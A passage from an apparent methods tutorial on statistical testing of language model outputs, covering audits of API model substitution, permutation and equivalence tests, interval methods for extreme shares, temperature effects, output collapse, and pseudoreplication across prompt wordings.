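One simple measure of similarity counts the positions where two answers have the same character or token. For one-word yes/no answers, the formula then reduces to twice the squared difference between the yes shares, which is 2 × 0.12² = 0.029 in the worked example. For longer answers, the formula can also detect differences that no single share would show.

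The test detected a range of deliberate alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 served a different distribution from Meta's released weights. If all 31 endpoints had been unchanged, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two.

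*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor draws about 100 answers from a local copy of the model and uses the local model's token probabilities to rank the provider's answer among them. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the provider's answers to many prompts cluster at one end, that is evidence that the provider has changed the model, whether by quantizing it, training it further, adding hidden instructions or replacing it.

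*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the discrepancy test had power below 0.2, and usually close to 0.05, on smaller models that a provider might have quantized. A power of 0.05 is useless for a test at the 5% level, because the test flags unchanged models just as often as changed ones. The paper also reports false results when the two copies ran on different inference software. The output distributions may really have differed slightly in those cases, so the test could correctly reject its null hypothesis and still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the weights are the same. With enough answers, the test can detect even a slight difference of this kind.

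### Small samples and the direction of a difference

White and colleagues' objection concerns runs that are easy to repeat, so it doesn't apply when each run is slow or expensive. Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent a task that takes several hours and runs it 20 times under each of two prompts. The agent succeeds 12 times with one prompt and 8 times with the other. The p-value for this difference is about 0.21. The test is useful here because it can keep the researcher from treating the gap between 60% and 40%, which is only four successes, as a finding.

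A test can also show which of two prompts has the larger share. Patra and Jha treat "the app raises scores" as a claim about direction, which holds whatever the size of the gain. If the claim is only about direction, it does not matter that an exact null is false. In the worked example, a significant result supports the claim that prompt A has the higher yes share, and the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction is at most 2.5%.

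That guarantee is weaker in small studies than it looks, because significant results in the right direction are rare there too. With true shares of 52.5% and 47.5% and 100 answers per prompt, about 3.5% of significant results point the wrong way. If the true difference is only 1 point, about a third do. Significant results from such studies also exaggerate the difference, because with 100 answers per prompt the observed gap must be at least about 14 points to be significant.

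### A permutation test on whole answers

Many studies sample paragraphs of text that don't reduce naturally to yes or no. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, adapt the shuffling test described earlier to such answers. Their null hypothesis is that a prompt and an altered version of it have the same output distribution. The procedure runs as follows:

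1. Draw k answers from each prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Score the similarity of each pair of answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Gather the similarities among the answers to the original prompt into one distribution, and the similarities between original and altered answers into another.
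4. Measure how far apart these two distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match. The result, ω, is the effect size.
5. Shuffle the 2k answers into two random groups of k and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.
6. Count the shuffles that give an ω at least as large as the observed one, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If both prompts have the same output distribution, the answers' labels are interchangeable, so the observed ω should be typical of the values obtained by shuffling the labels. Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the observed grouping as one of the possible shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1000, or 0.001.

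The researcher has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities between them. Twenty answers per prompt yield 190 similarities within the original group and 400 between the groups, but all 590 similarities come from 40 answers, so one odd answer affects dozens of similarities. In an earlier version of the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), the same researchers shuffled similarities. They switched to shuffling answers in 2025 because the similarities are correlated.

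In their main demonstration, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction to act in some role. They expected no change in the answers for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, but a change for four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fitted this pattern. Together they had no significant results out of eight for the medical roles and five out of eight for the others. Several smaller models did not fit, including Google's Gemma-2-9B, which had significant shifts for three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust.

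That conclusion relies heavily on the non-significant results, which can change with the choice of distance measure or embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance, all eight roles produced significant shifts, including doctor and nurse. Three of the eight roles were significant with their usual embedding model, and all eight were significant with each of three alternatives. They describe the significance decisions as comparatively consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The sizes of the shifts are more consistent, with the comedian and the child changing the answers most under most of the measures and embeddings. This pattern is what one would expect if every role changes the output distribution and more sensitive methods detect more of the changes.

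Another of their experiments gives the p-values a better reference point. They asked for advice on heart disease and changed details about the patient, some that should not affect the advice, such as the name, and some that should, such as the cholesterol level. They then calculated how often the test flagged each kind of change. They count a flag after a name change as a false positive, even if the name really did change the output distribution, because they want to know whether the model responds to the right details.

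### Testing against a difference that matters

A researcher can also avoid the false-null objection by choosing a null hypothesis that might be true. The first step is to set the *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In Patra and Jha's running example, a school district decides before its trial that a reading improvement of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of an app. For two prompts, a researcher might choose 5 percentage points, perhaps because trivial rewordings of a question change the share by about that much.

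An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher tests the hypothesis that A's share exceeds B's by 5 points or more, and also the hypothesis that B's exceeds A's by 5 points or more. Rejecting both supports the claim that the difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction. Suppose the observed difference is 1 point and both shares are near 50%. The equivalence column gives the larger of the two p-values, since both have to be small:

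| Answers per prompt | p-value for no difference | p-value for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

With 200 answers per prompt, the researcher can conclude almost nothing, and it would be a mistake to read the p-value of 0.84 as proof that the prompts are equivalent. With 2,000, there is good support for the claim that the difference is negligible. With 50,000, the difference is statistically significant, but the data also show that it is too small to matter.

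The same threshold can make an ordinary test more demanding. In the worked example, the researcher could test whether prompt A's yes share exceeds prompt B's by more than 5 points. The observed difference of 12 points is 7 points, or 1.42 standard errors, above the threshold, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08. The data are therefore good evidence of some difference, but weaker evidence of a difference large enough to matter. With this test, the researcher can no longer make a trivial difference significant just by collecting more answers, because if the true difference is 1 point, the p-value moves towards 1 as the sample grows.

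Researchers have to set the threshold for a negligible difference before they see the data. A researcher who sees a difference of 4 points and then decides that anything under 5 is negligible has not tested whether the difference is negligible.

### Many prompts, settings and scoring rules

The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test chosen in advance. If a researcher separately tests 20 changes of wording that have no effect, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Language models make this kind of search easy. Five wordings, four temperatures and three scoring rules give 60 combinations, and 60 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time. The real rate would be lower, because different scoring rules reuse the same answers, but still far above 5%.

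If every wording has some small effect, there are no false positives in the strict sense, but a study can still exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose a researcher compares 20 pairs of prompts, with 200 answers per prompt, and reports the pair with the largest difference in the predicted direction. Even if every true difference were close to zero, that pair would show a difference of about 9 points on average.

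The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Rauba and colleagues recommend it for their own method. Their experiment with roles ran 72 tests (eight roles for each of nine models), and 18 had p below 0.05. If no role had any effect, we would expect about 3.6. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 72, or about 0.0007, and at most two results could meet it, both for the comedian role.

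The correction reduces power, but a researcher whose model is cheap to run can restore it by sampling more answers. Under Rauba and colleagues' formula, detecting the same effect with 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many answers per comparison with 20 tests as with one. A researcher who wants to stop as soon as a result becomes significant can use an *e-value*, a method designed for repeated checks. In Patra and Jha's simulation of such checks, it cut the false-positive rate from 37.6% to 2.2%.

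No correction works if the researcher doesn't disclose the tests. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much undisclosed choices can change the results of studies that use simulated respondents. The study took 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and had language models answer as each of them. It crossed nine models with several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of presenting the questions. This gave 252 combinations, nearly all of which a researcher could defend.

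Among the 85 people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. Across the combinations that gave usable data, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 respondents, a correlation above about 0.21 or below about −0.21 is significant at the 5% level. Two researchers could therefore ask the same question, make different but reasonable choices, and report significant results with opposite signs.

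Small changes in temperature changed the correlation. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. At temperature 0.5 the correlation was 0.00, and at 1.5 it was −0.18. Random sampling of answers probably explains only part of the spread, since correlations for the 31 usable combinations at temperature zero still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

Cummins then re-examined a widely cited study by Argyle and collaborators, who had used GPT-3 to fill in missing answers for respondents to a 2016 American election survey. The pattern of associations among the simulated answers correlated at 0.72 with the pattern in the human data. Cummins repeated the procedure with 500 respondents and 66 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and background information. Only 53 combinations gave enough data to analyze, partly because some models refused to guess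 a person's race, age or gender. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher also could not rely on the best settings from one study in the next. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full background information did best here, but in the questionnaire study it ranked near the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation.

Cummins recommends *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data. For simulated respondents, the plan should name the quantity of interest, the human benchmark and the standard for success. Some evidence from psychology suggests that binding plans change what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which the first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of standard articles and 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Part of that gap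 may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

He also asks researchers to report the result of every combination they tried, in a chart called a *specification curve* that orders the estimates from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether a reported effect is typical or at one end of the range.

A researcher can search for good settings on one half of the data and test the chosen settings on the other half. Cummins tried this with both of his datasets. In the questionnaire data, with about 42 people in each half, the best combination of settings came within 0.003 of the human correlation in the first half but missed it by 0.381 in the second. In the election survey, with about 250 people in each half, the best combination's correlation fell only from 0.877 in the first half to 0.804 in the second.

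## Confidence intervals and effect sizes for model answers

In the worked example, the two prompts differed by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22. Each prompt's share of yes answers also has its own interval. Prompt A got 124 yes answers out of 200, so the same method gives 62% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 55% to 69%. This interval accounts only for the error that comes from sampling 200 of the answers the configuration could produce.

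### What the interval leaves out

If the researcher collects 20,000 answers to prompt A and the share stays at 62%, the interval shrinks to between 61.3% and 62.7%. Suppose five other natural wordings of the question have true yes shares of 48%, 57%, 60%, 66% and 71%. The interval from 200 answers contains three of those values, and the interval from 20,000 contains none. Neither calculation used any information about other wordings, so the wide interval contained three of their shares by luck. Collecting more answers to prompt A does not reduce the uncertainty about other wordings or model versions.

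A confidence interval also doesn't account for bias in how the answers are scored. Researchers often use a second model, called an *LLM judge*, to score long answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with known faults, such as a preference for longer answers. If prompt A makes answers longer, such a judge will score them higher even when human readers see no difference in quality, and collecting more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong value. High agreement between the judge and human raters did not solve the problem. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, in which people score a random subset of the answers. The researcher uses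 that subset to estimate the judge's average error, corrects the full set for it, and calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction.

### Shares near 0 or 1

Models often give the same answer to a question nearly every time, so researchers regularly see shares such as 0%, 1% or 100%. The formula used so far works badly for such shares. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. When the true share is close to zero, the distribution of the observed share is lopsided, because the count of yes answers cannot go below zero. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed share, so if a sample happens to contain too few yes answers, the estimated standard error will be too small as well.

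Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that in the extreme case where the observed share is exactly 0 or 1, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. With 200 answers and a true yes share of 1%, about 13% of studies will get no yes answers and report an interval from 0% to 0%. Across all studies with this sample size and true share, the nominal 95% interval contains the true share only about 86.5% of the time.

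There are three common alternatives. The *Wilson interval* tests every candidate share p against the data and keeps those that satisfy

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of answers. The standard error on the right comes from the candidate share instead of the observed one, so it does not vanish when p̂ is zero. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

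[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The *exact interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. The upper end of a 95% interval is the share at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the share at which the observed count or a higher one would. The interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

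A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each share was before the data were collected. With a uniform prior, every share from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible, and after y yes answers out of n, the share follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. A researcher who accepts the prior can say that the share has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

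| Method | 0 yes out of 200 | 3 yes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.2% to 3.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| Exact | 0% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 4.3% |

For 124 yes answers out of 200, the four methods give interval endpoints within half a percentage point of each other, so the choice of method matters only when nearly all the answers are the same.

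When no sampled answer is a yes, a researcher usually wants to know how large the true share of yes answers could still be, which calls for a one-sided bound. If the true share is p, the probability of 200 answers without a yes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1.49%, so after 0 out of 200 the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1.5%. For n answers without a yes, the bound is approximately 3/n. This is a weaker claim than "the model never does this." If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1.5% of its replies to a question that 10,000 people ask each day, 150 people a day would receive it. Showing that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a yes.

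For the difference between two prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that takes a few lines of code. The researcher draws 2,000 values from each prompt's beta distribution, subtracts one set from the other, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. In the worked example this gives an interval from about 2 to 21 points, almost the same as the earlier interval. The proportion of positive differences, about 99%, is the probability that prompt A has the higher yes share, given the uniform priors.

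### How often the intervals capture the true share

The *coverage* of an interval method is how often its intervals contain the true value. To measure it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true shares uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets from each share at each of four sample sizes up to 100. With 100 answers per dataset, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true share 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size. This test somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because intervals with a uniform prior must have the right average coverage when the true shares are drawn uniformly. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that mostly succeed or mostly fail, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

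Arawjo ran a harder test to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulation used twelve true shares from 2% to 98%, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of share and sample size. The target was again 95%:

| Number of answers | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% |
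| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% |

Some individual cases were much worse than these averages. In the worst scenario, the normal approximation covered the true share only 16.6% of the time. Coverage is similarly low, about 18%, for ten answers and a true share of 2%, because 82% of such samples contain no successes and give a zero-width interval at zero, which misses the true share. The approximation did better when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, with 84.9% coverage at 15 items and 94.9% at 100.

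The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the true share as well as the sample size. Its 95% interval contains the true share 94.3% of the time with 100 answers and a true share of 50%, but only 86.5% of the time with 200 answers and a true share of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the approximation becomes reliable.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for single shares. Its coverage averaged 95.3% and was 90.8% in the worst case. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95.0%, but it was about 10% wider on average. The exact interval is the better choice when missing the true share would have serious consequences, as in a test for dangerous answers. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had average coverage of 94.9%, but this fell to 81.0% in its worst scenario.

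Both papers advise against the *bootstrap* for small samples. This popular method draws new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. If all 200 observed answers are "no", every new sample is all "no" too, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. In Arawjo's simulation, bootstrap intervals contained the true share 69.4% of the time with 15 answers and 91.4% with 100, about the same as the normal approximation.

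Intervals for average ratings can have the same problem. On simulated ratings from 1 to 5, the standard interval for a mean (the t-interval) had 94.7% coverage, but it too has zero width when every answer is the same. A researcher who gets 200 ratings of 4 can use the bound for shares instead. At most 1.5% of the answers are likely to be something other than 4, so the true mean is likely to lie between about 3.96 (if all of those were 1s) and 4.01 (if all were 5s).

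### How temperature changes an effect

An interval shows how precisely a researcher has measured an effect under one configuration. The effect itself can depend heavily on the temperature, even if the model and both prompts stay the same. Suppose the answer is a single token, either "Yes" or "No". With the softmax formula, the yes share depends only on the gap between the two tokens' scores and on the temperature T:

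yes share = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T))

Suppose "Yes" leads by 0.1 under prompt A and trails by 0.1 under prompt B. The last column of the table gives the effect size in standard deviations (*Cohen's d*).

| Temperature | Yes share, prompt A | Yes share, prompt B | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 2.5 points | 0.05 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points | 0.20 |
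| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points | 1.04 |
| Limit of zero | 100% | 0% | 100 points | no finite value |

A team sampling at temperature 1 would report a barely visible effect, and a team sampling at 0.1 would report a very large one. Both would be right about their own configuration, although the model's internal scores, and so its response to the change of wording, are identical in every row.

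If both prompts favour the same answer, lowering the temperature can instead shrink the difference between them. For example, if the prompts produce that answer 95% and 88% of the time at temperature 1, the 7-point difference can fall to 1.5 points at temperature 0.5.

This formula holds only for one-token answers. In a longer answer, the decoder applies the temperature separately at each token, and the yes share is the sum of the probabilities of many different texts. Suppose an answer opens with "Sure" (40%), "Sadly" (30%) or "Unfortunately" (30%), and that "Sure" always leads to a yes and the other two always lead to a no. The yes share is 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 47%, and in the limit of zero it reaches 100%, because "Sure" is the most likely opening. For a one-token answer with the same 40% yes share, the share would instead fall to 31% and then to zero. For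 long answers, a researcher can't calculate the effect of temperature from the yes share and has to sample at each setting.

Some evidence suggests that temperature may hardly affect accuracy. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, with ten attempts at each question. Average accuracy stayed roughly level from temperature 0 to 1. On a 1,000-question exam taken by GPT-3.5, the test for any difference among the eleven temperatures gave p = 0.40.

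That result concerns an average over many questions. On two of the ten subject exams, the test did find significant differences, and Renze and Guven traced them to individual problems. At temperature 0 the model got a problem either right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures its answers were more mixed. These changes roughly cancelled out across the exam. They can't cancel out in a study that compares two prompts on a single question.

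### Standardised effects when answers barely vary

Psychologists often report Cohen's d because it allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Model answers can easily produce values far beyond that range, because d divides the difference between means by the spread of the answers, which can be very small.

Suppose a model rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. Under prompt A it gives a 4 in 98% of its answers and a 3 in the rest, and under prompt B the proportions are reversed. The means are 3.98 and 3.02, a difference of 0.96 points. The standard deviation under each prompt is 0.14, so Cohen's d is 6.9. If two groups of people differed by the same 0.96 points, but the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of 1.1, d would be 0.87. The model's d is nearly eight times as large because its answers vary less.

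The standard deviations for the people and the model measure different kinds of variation, so the effect sizes do not show that the wording affected the model eight times as strongly as it affected the people. When each person answers once, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people, and a d of 0.87 means that the shift is a little smaller than a typical difference between individuals. The model's standard deviation measures how much one configuration's answers vary when it answers repeatedly, and the researcher can change it with the temperature setting. The closest human equivalent would be the variation in one person's answers to the same question on many occasions, with no memory of the earlier ones.

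To compare the model's effect with the human effect, a researcher can divide the model's raw difference by the human standard deviation (0.96/1.1 = 0.87), which puts both effects in the same units. The comparison does not show that the model and the people changed their ratings for the same reason.

### Collapse towards one answer

Answers from current chat models often vary very little. Much of the evidence comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026). *Instruction tuning* is the further training that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. Most of the paper's experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate requests per condition.

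When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of requests. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97%. Jang and colleagues also asked it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times, and B all 200 times when they swapped the percentages. Five other instruction-tuned models, including newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also each gave one number between 1 and 100 disproportionately often.

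With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, the model put almost all its probability on one answer. That answer's token score was 14.75 higher than the other's, which at temperature 1 gives the other answer a probability of about one in 2.5 million. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

Survey questions gave a similar but less extreme result. Jang and colleagues took 20 opinion questions with five-point scales from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as five different simulated respondents, 50 times for each pairing of question and respondent. In 57 of the 100 pairings, all 50 answers were identical. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the answers. Fifty identical answers don't rule out variation, since the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a different answer is 5.8%.

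The same model could describe distributions that its sampled answers did not match. Jang and colleagues measured errors by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On five target distributions, the average distance was 0.52 when they asked for one answer at a time and 0.03 when they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar gap in older models, which could often name the right probability distribution for a situation but generated numbers that did not fit it.

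To find where the collapse comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models saw none, which could have contributed to the increase. To remove this difference, they kept the prompt fixed in a follow-up experiment and added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model in steps. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it.

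The word "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong, since the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target. The findings are consistent with the earlier account of sampling, because the decoder still draws every answer at random, but from an output distribution with nearly all its probability on one answer. Jang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's probabilities, not to a lack of randomness.

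A model that answers one prompt consistently may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. They measured the spread of each simulated respondent's answers by entropy, which is 0 when all answers are identical and 1.61 when five options are equally common. Varying the prompt raised entropy by 0.417 on average. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 added only 0.069, and changing spaces and punctuation added 0.003. A study that uses only one format will therefore get very consistent answers and a narrow interval, even when a different order of options would have changed the result.

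### What to report

A study should report the raw difference first, in percentage points or scale points, with its confidence interval and the sampling temperature. Readers can understand a 12-point difference without knowing how much the answers varied, and can judge whether it matters for a given use. If the study also reports Cohen's d, it should give the standard deviation, so that readers can see whether a large d comes from a large shift or from answers that hardly vary.

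Researchers should also report how often each answer occurred under each prompt. A mean rating of 3 can come from 200 threes or from 100 ones and 100 fives. A rise of 0.2 in the mean can come from 20% of the answers moving up one point or from 5% moving from 1 to 5. The counts distinguish these cases and let other researchers calculate whichever interval or effect size they prefer.

A *temperature sweep* repeats the comparison at several settings, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and reports every result. If prompt A has the higher yes share at all of them, the direction of the effect does not depend on which temperature the researcher chose within that range. If the difference grows from 5 points to 46 as the temperature falls, no single effect size describes the model, and reporting only one setting would mislead readers. For one-token answers, the researcher can read the token probabilities once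 and calculate the difference at every temperature. For longer answers, each setting needs its own sample and a check that the text still makes sense. In Renze and Guven's study, GPT-3.5 became less accurate above temperature 1 and incoherent by 1.6, so a difference between prompts at 1.6 could reflect how the researcher scored incoherent answers.

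## What counts as an independent observation

The 400 answers in the worked example are independent observations of two output distributions. But they come from only two wordings and one model, so a researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about wordings or models in general has far fewer than 400 independent observations.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this error *pseudoreplication* in 1984. Suppose an agronomist spreads fertiliser on one field, leaves a second field alone, and measures 100 plants in each. The 200 measurements show how the two fields differ, but they are weak evidence about the fertiliser's effect, because the fields may also differ in soil or drainage, and all 100 plants in a field share those conditions. The agronomist needs more fields, because measuring more plants in the same two would not solve this problem.

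Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the idea to language models. The *unit of observation* is a single answer to a single question. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as the model in a comparison of models or the prompt in a study of prompt variations. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher queries each of 30 models 20 times and averages the answers by model, the researcher has 600 observations but a sample size of 30 for the analysis.

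### The levels at which answers vary

The number of independent observations depends on the claim, because each claim generalises over something different:

| What varies | Example of a claim | What the researcher must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | This prompt gets more yes answers than that one | Requests, each in a new conversation |
| Wordings | Polite questions get more yes answers than blunt ones | Pairs of polite and blunt wordings |
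| Test items | This model is worse at fractions than at decimals | Problems of each kind |
| Conversations | This model becomes more agreeable in long chats | Whole conversations |
| Model versions | Updates to this chatbot rarely change its advice | Updates |
| Training runs | Training on this dataset makes models more cautious | Training, from a new random start |

Most claims in published studies involve more than one row. The claim "Polite questions get more yes answers from language models" covers answers, wordings and models, and probably topics. But a claim does not have to cover every row. A hospital that has settled on one model and one prompt for its triage chatbot can learn what it needs about that prompt from repeated answers.

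Answers from a single conversation form a cluster because each one depends on the text before it. Lin compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a single participant who reads 40 sentences in a psychology experiment.

### Whether answers from one model are independent

Lin writes that analysing individual answers "as though they were independent participants is pseudoreplication". Other researchers routinely treat fresh answers as independent draws, as Rauba and colleagues do in their permutation test. This is correct for a fixed configuration, for the reasons given in an earlier section. The two positions are compatible because they concern different estimands.

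Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that answers to the same prompt in fresh contexts may be "conditionally independent draws" from the model's output distribution, but objects to treating them as answers from different people. Lin's example is a study that analyses 1,000 answers at temperature 1 as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Under Lin's scheme, a study of repeated runs can count each new session as a unit, so the same 1,000 answers would be 1,000 units if the claim were only about that prompt and that model.

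A short calculation shows how the same answers can be both independent and correlated. Let θⱼ be the share of yes answers under wording j, and let σ_b be the standard deviation of these shares across all the wordings that the claim covers. Take two answers to the same wording, Y₁ and Y₂, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | wording j) = 0

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(θⱼ) = σ_b²

When the wording is fixed, one answer carries no information about the next. If the wording is instead chosen at random, a yes is slight evidence that the chosen wording favours yes, which makes another yes to the same wording a little more likely.

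Suppose the average share of yes answers is 50% and the standard deviation between wordings is 10 percentage points. If the first answer to a randomly chosen wording is yes, the probability that the second is also yes rises from 50% to 52%. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.04, which is small but has a large effect on the standard error when there are hundreds of answers per wording.

In *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, Gallo, Goh and colleagues re-examined a paper from the medical journal *JAMA* and concluded that ignoring the correlation between repeated answers leads to misleading statements about statistical significance.

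### The standard error of an average over wordings

Suppose a researcher draws P wordings at random from the natural ways to ask a question, collects n answers to each, and averages all P × n answers. The variance of that average is

Var(average) = σ_b² / P + σ_w² / (P × n)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. σ_w² is the average variance of the answers within one wording. For yes/no answers with an average share of μ, σ_w² equals μ(1 − μ) − σ_b². Adding answers per wording reduces only the second term, while adding wordings reduces both.

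With μ = 0.5 and σ_b = 0.10, the variance within a wording is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. For ten wordings with 100 answers each,

√(0.01/10 + 0.24/1,000) = √0.00124 = 0.035

A researcher who ignored the wordings would calculate √(0.25/1,000) = 0.016, which is less than half the correct value. The table gives the correct standard error for several ways of spending the same 1,000 requests:

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error |
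|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

The usual formula gives the correct standard error only in the last row, where each answer responds to a different wording. With a single wording, the true standard error is more than six times what the formula gives. With ten wordings, the standard error would still be 3.2 points even if the number of answers were unlimited.

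The correlation between answers to the same wording is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of n answers each, it equals 1 + (n − 1) × ICC. With 100 answers per wording, it is 1 + 99 × 0.04 = 4.96, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 202 answers each with its own wording. If all 1,000 answers share one wording, the design effect is about 41 and the effective sample size is about 24.

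A researcher with only one wording also cannot estimate σ_b, because the data contain no second wording for comparison.

The formula assumes that the researcher drew the wordings at random. But researchers usually write the wordings themselves or ask a language model for paraphrases, and nobody has a list of all the natural ways to ask a question. The result then applies to other wordings only to the extent that they resemble the chosen ones, just as with a survey of whichever students happen to be in class.

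### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

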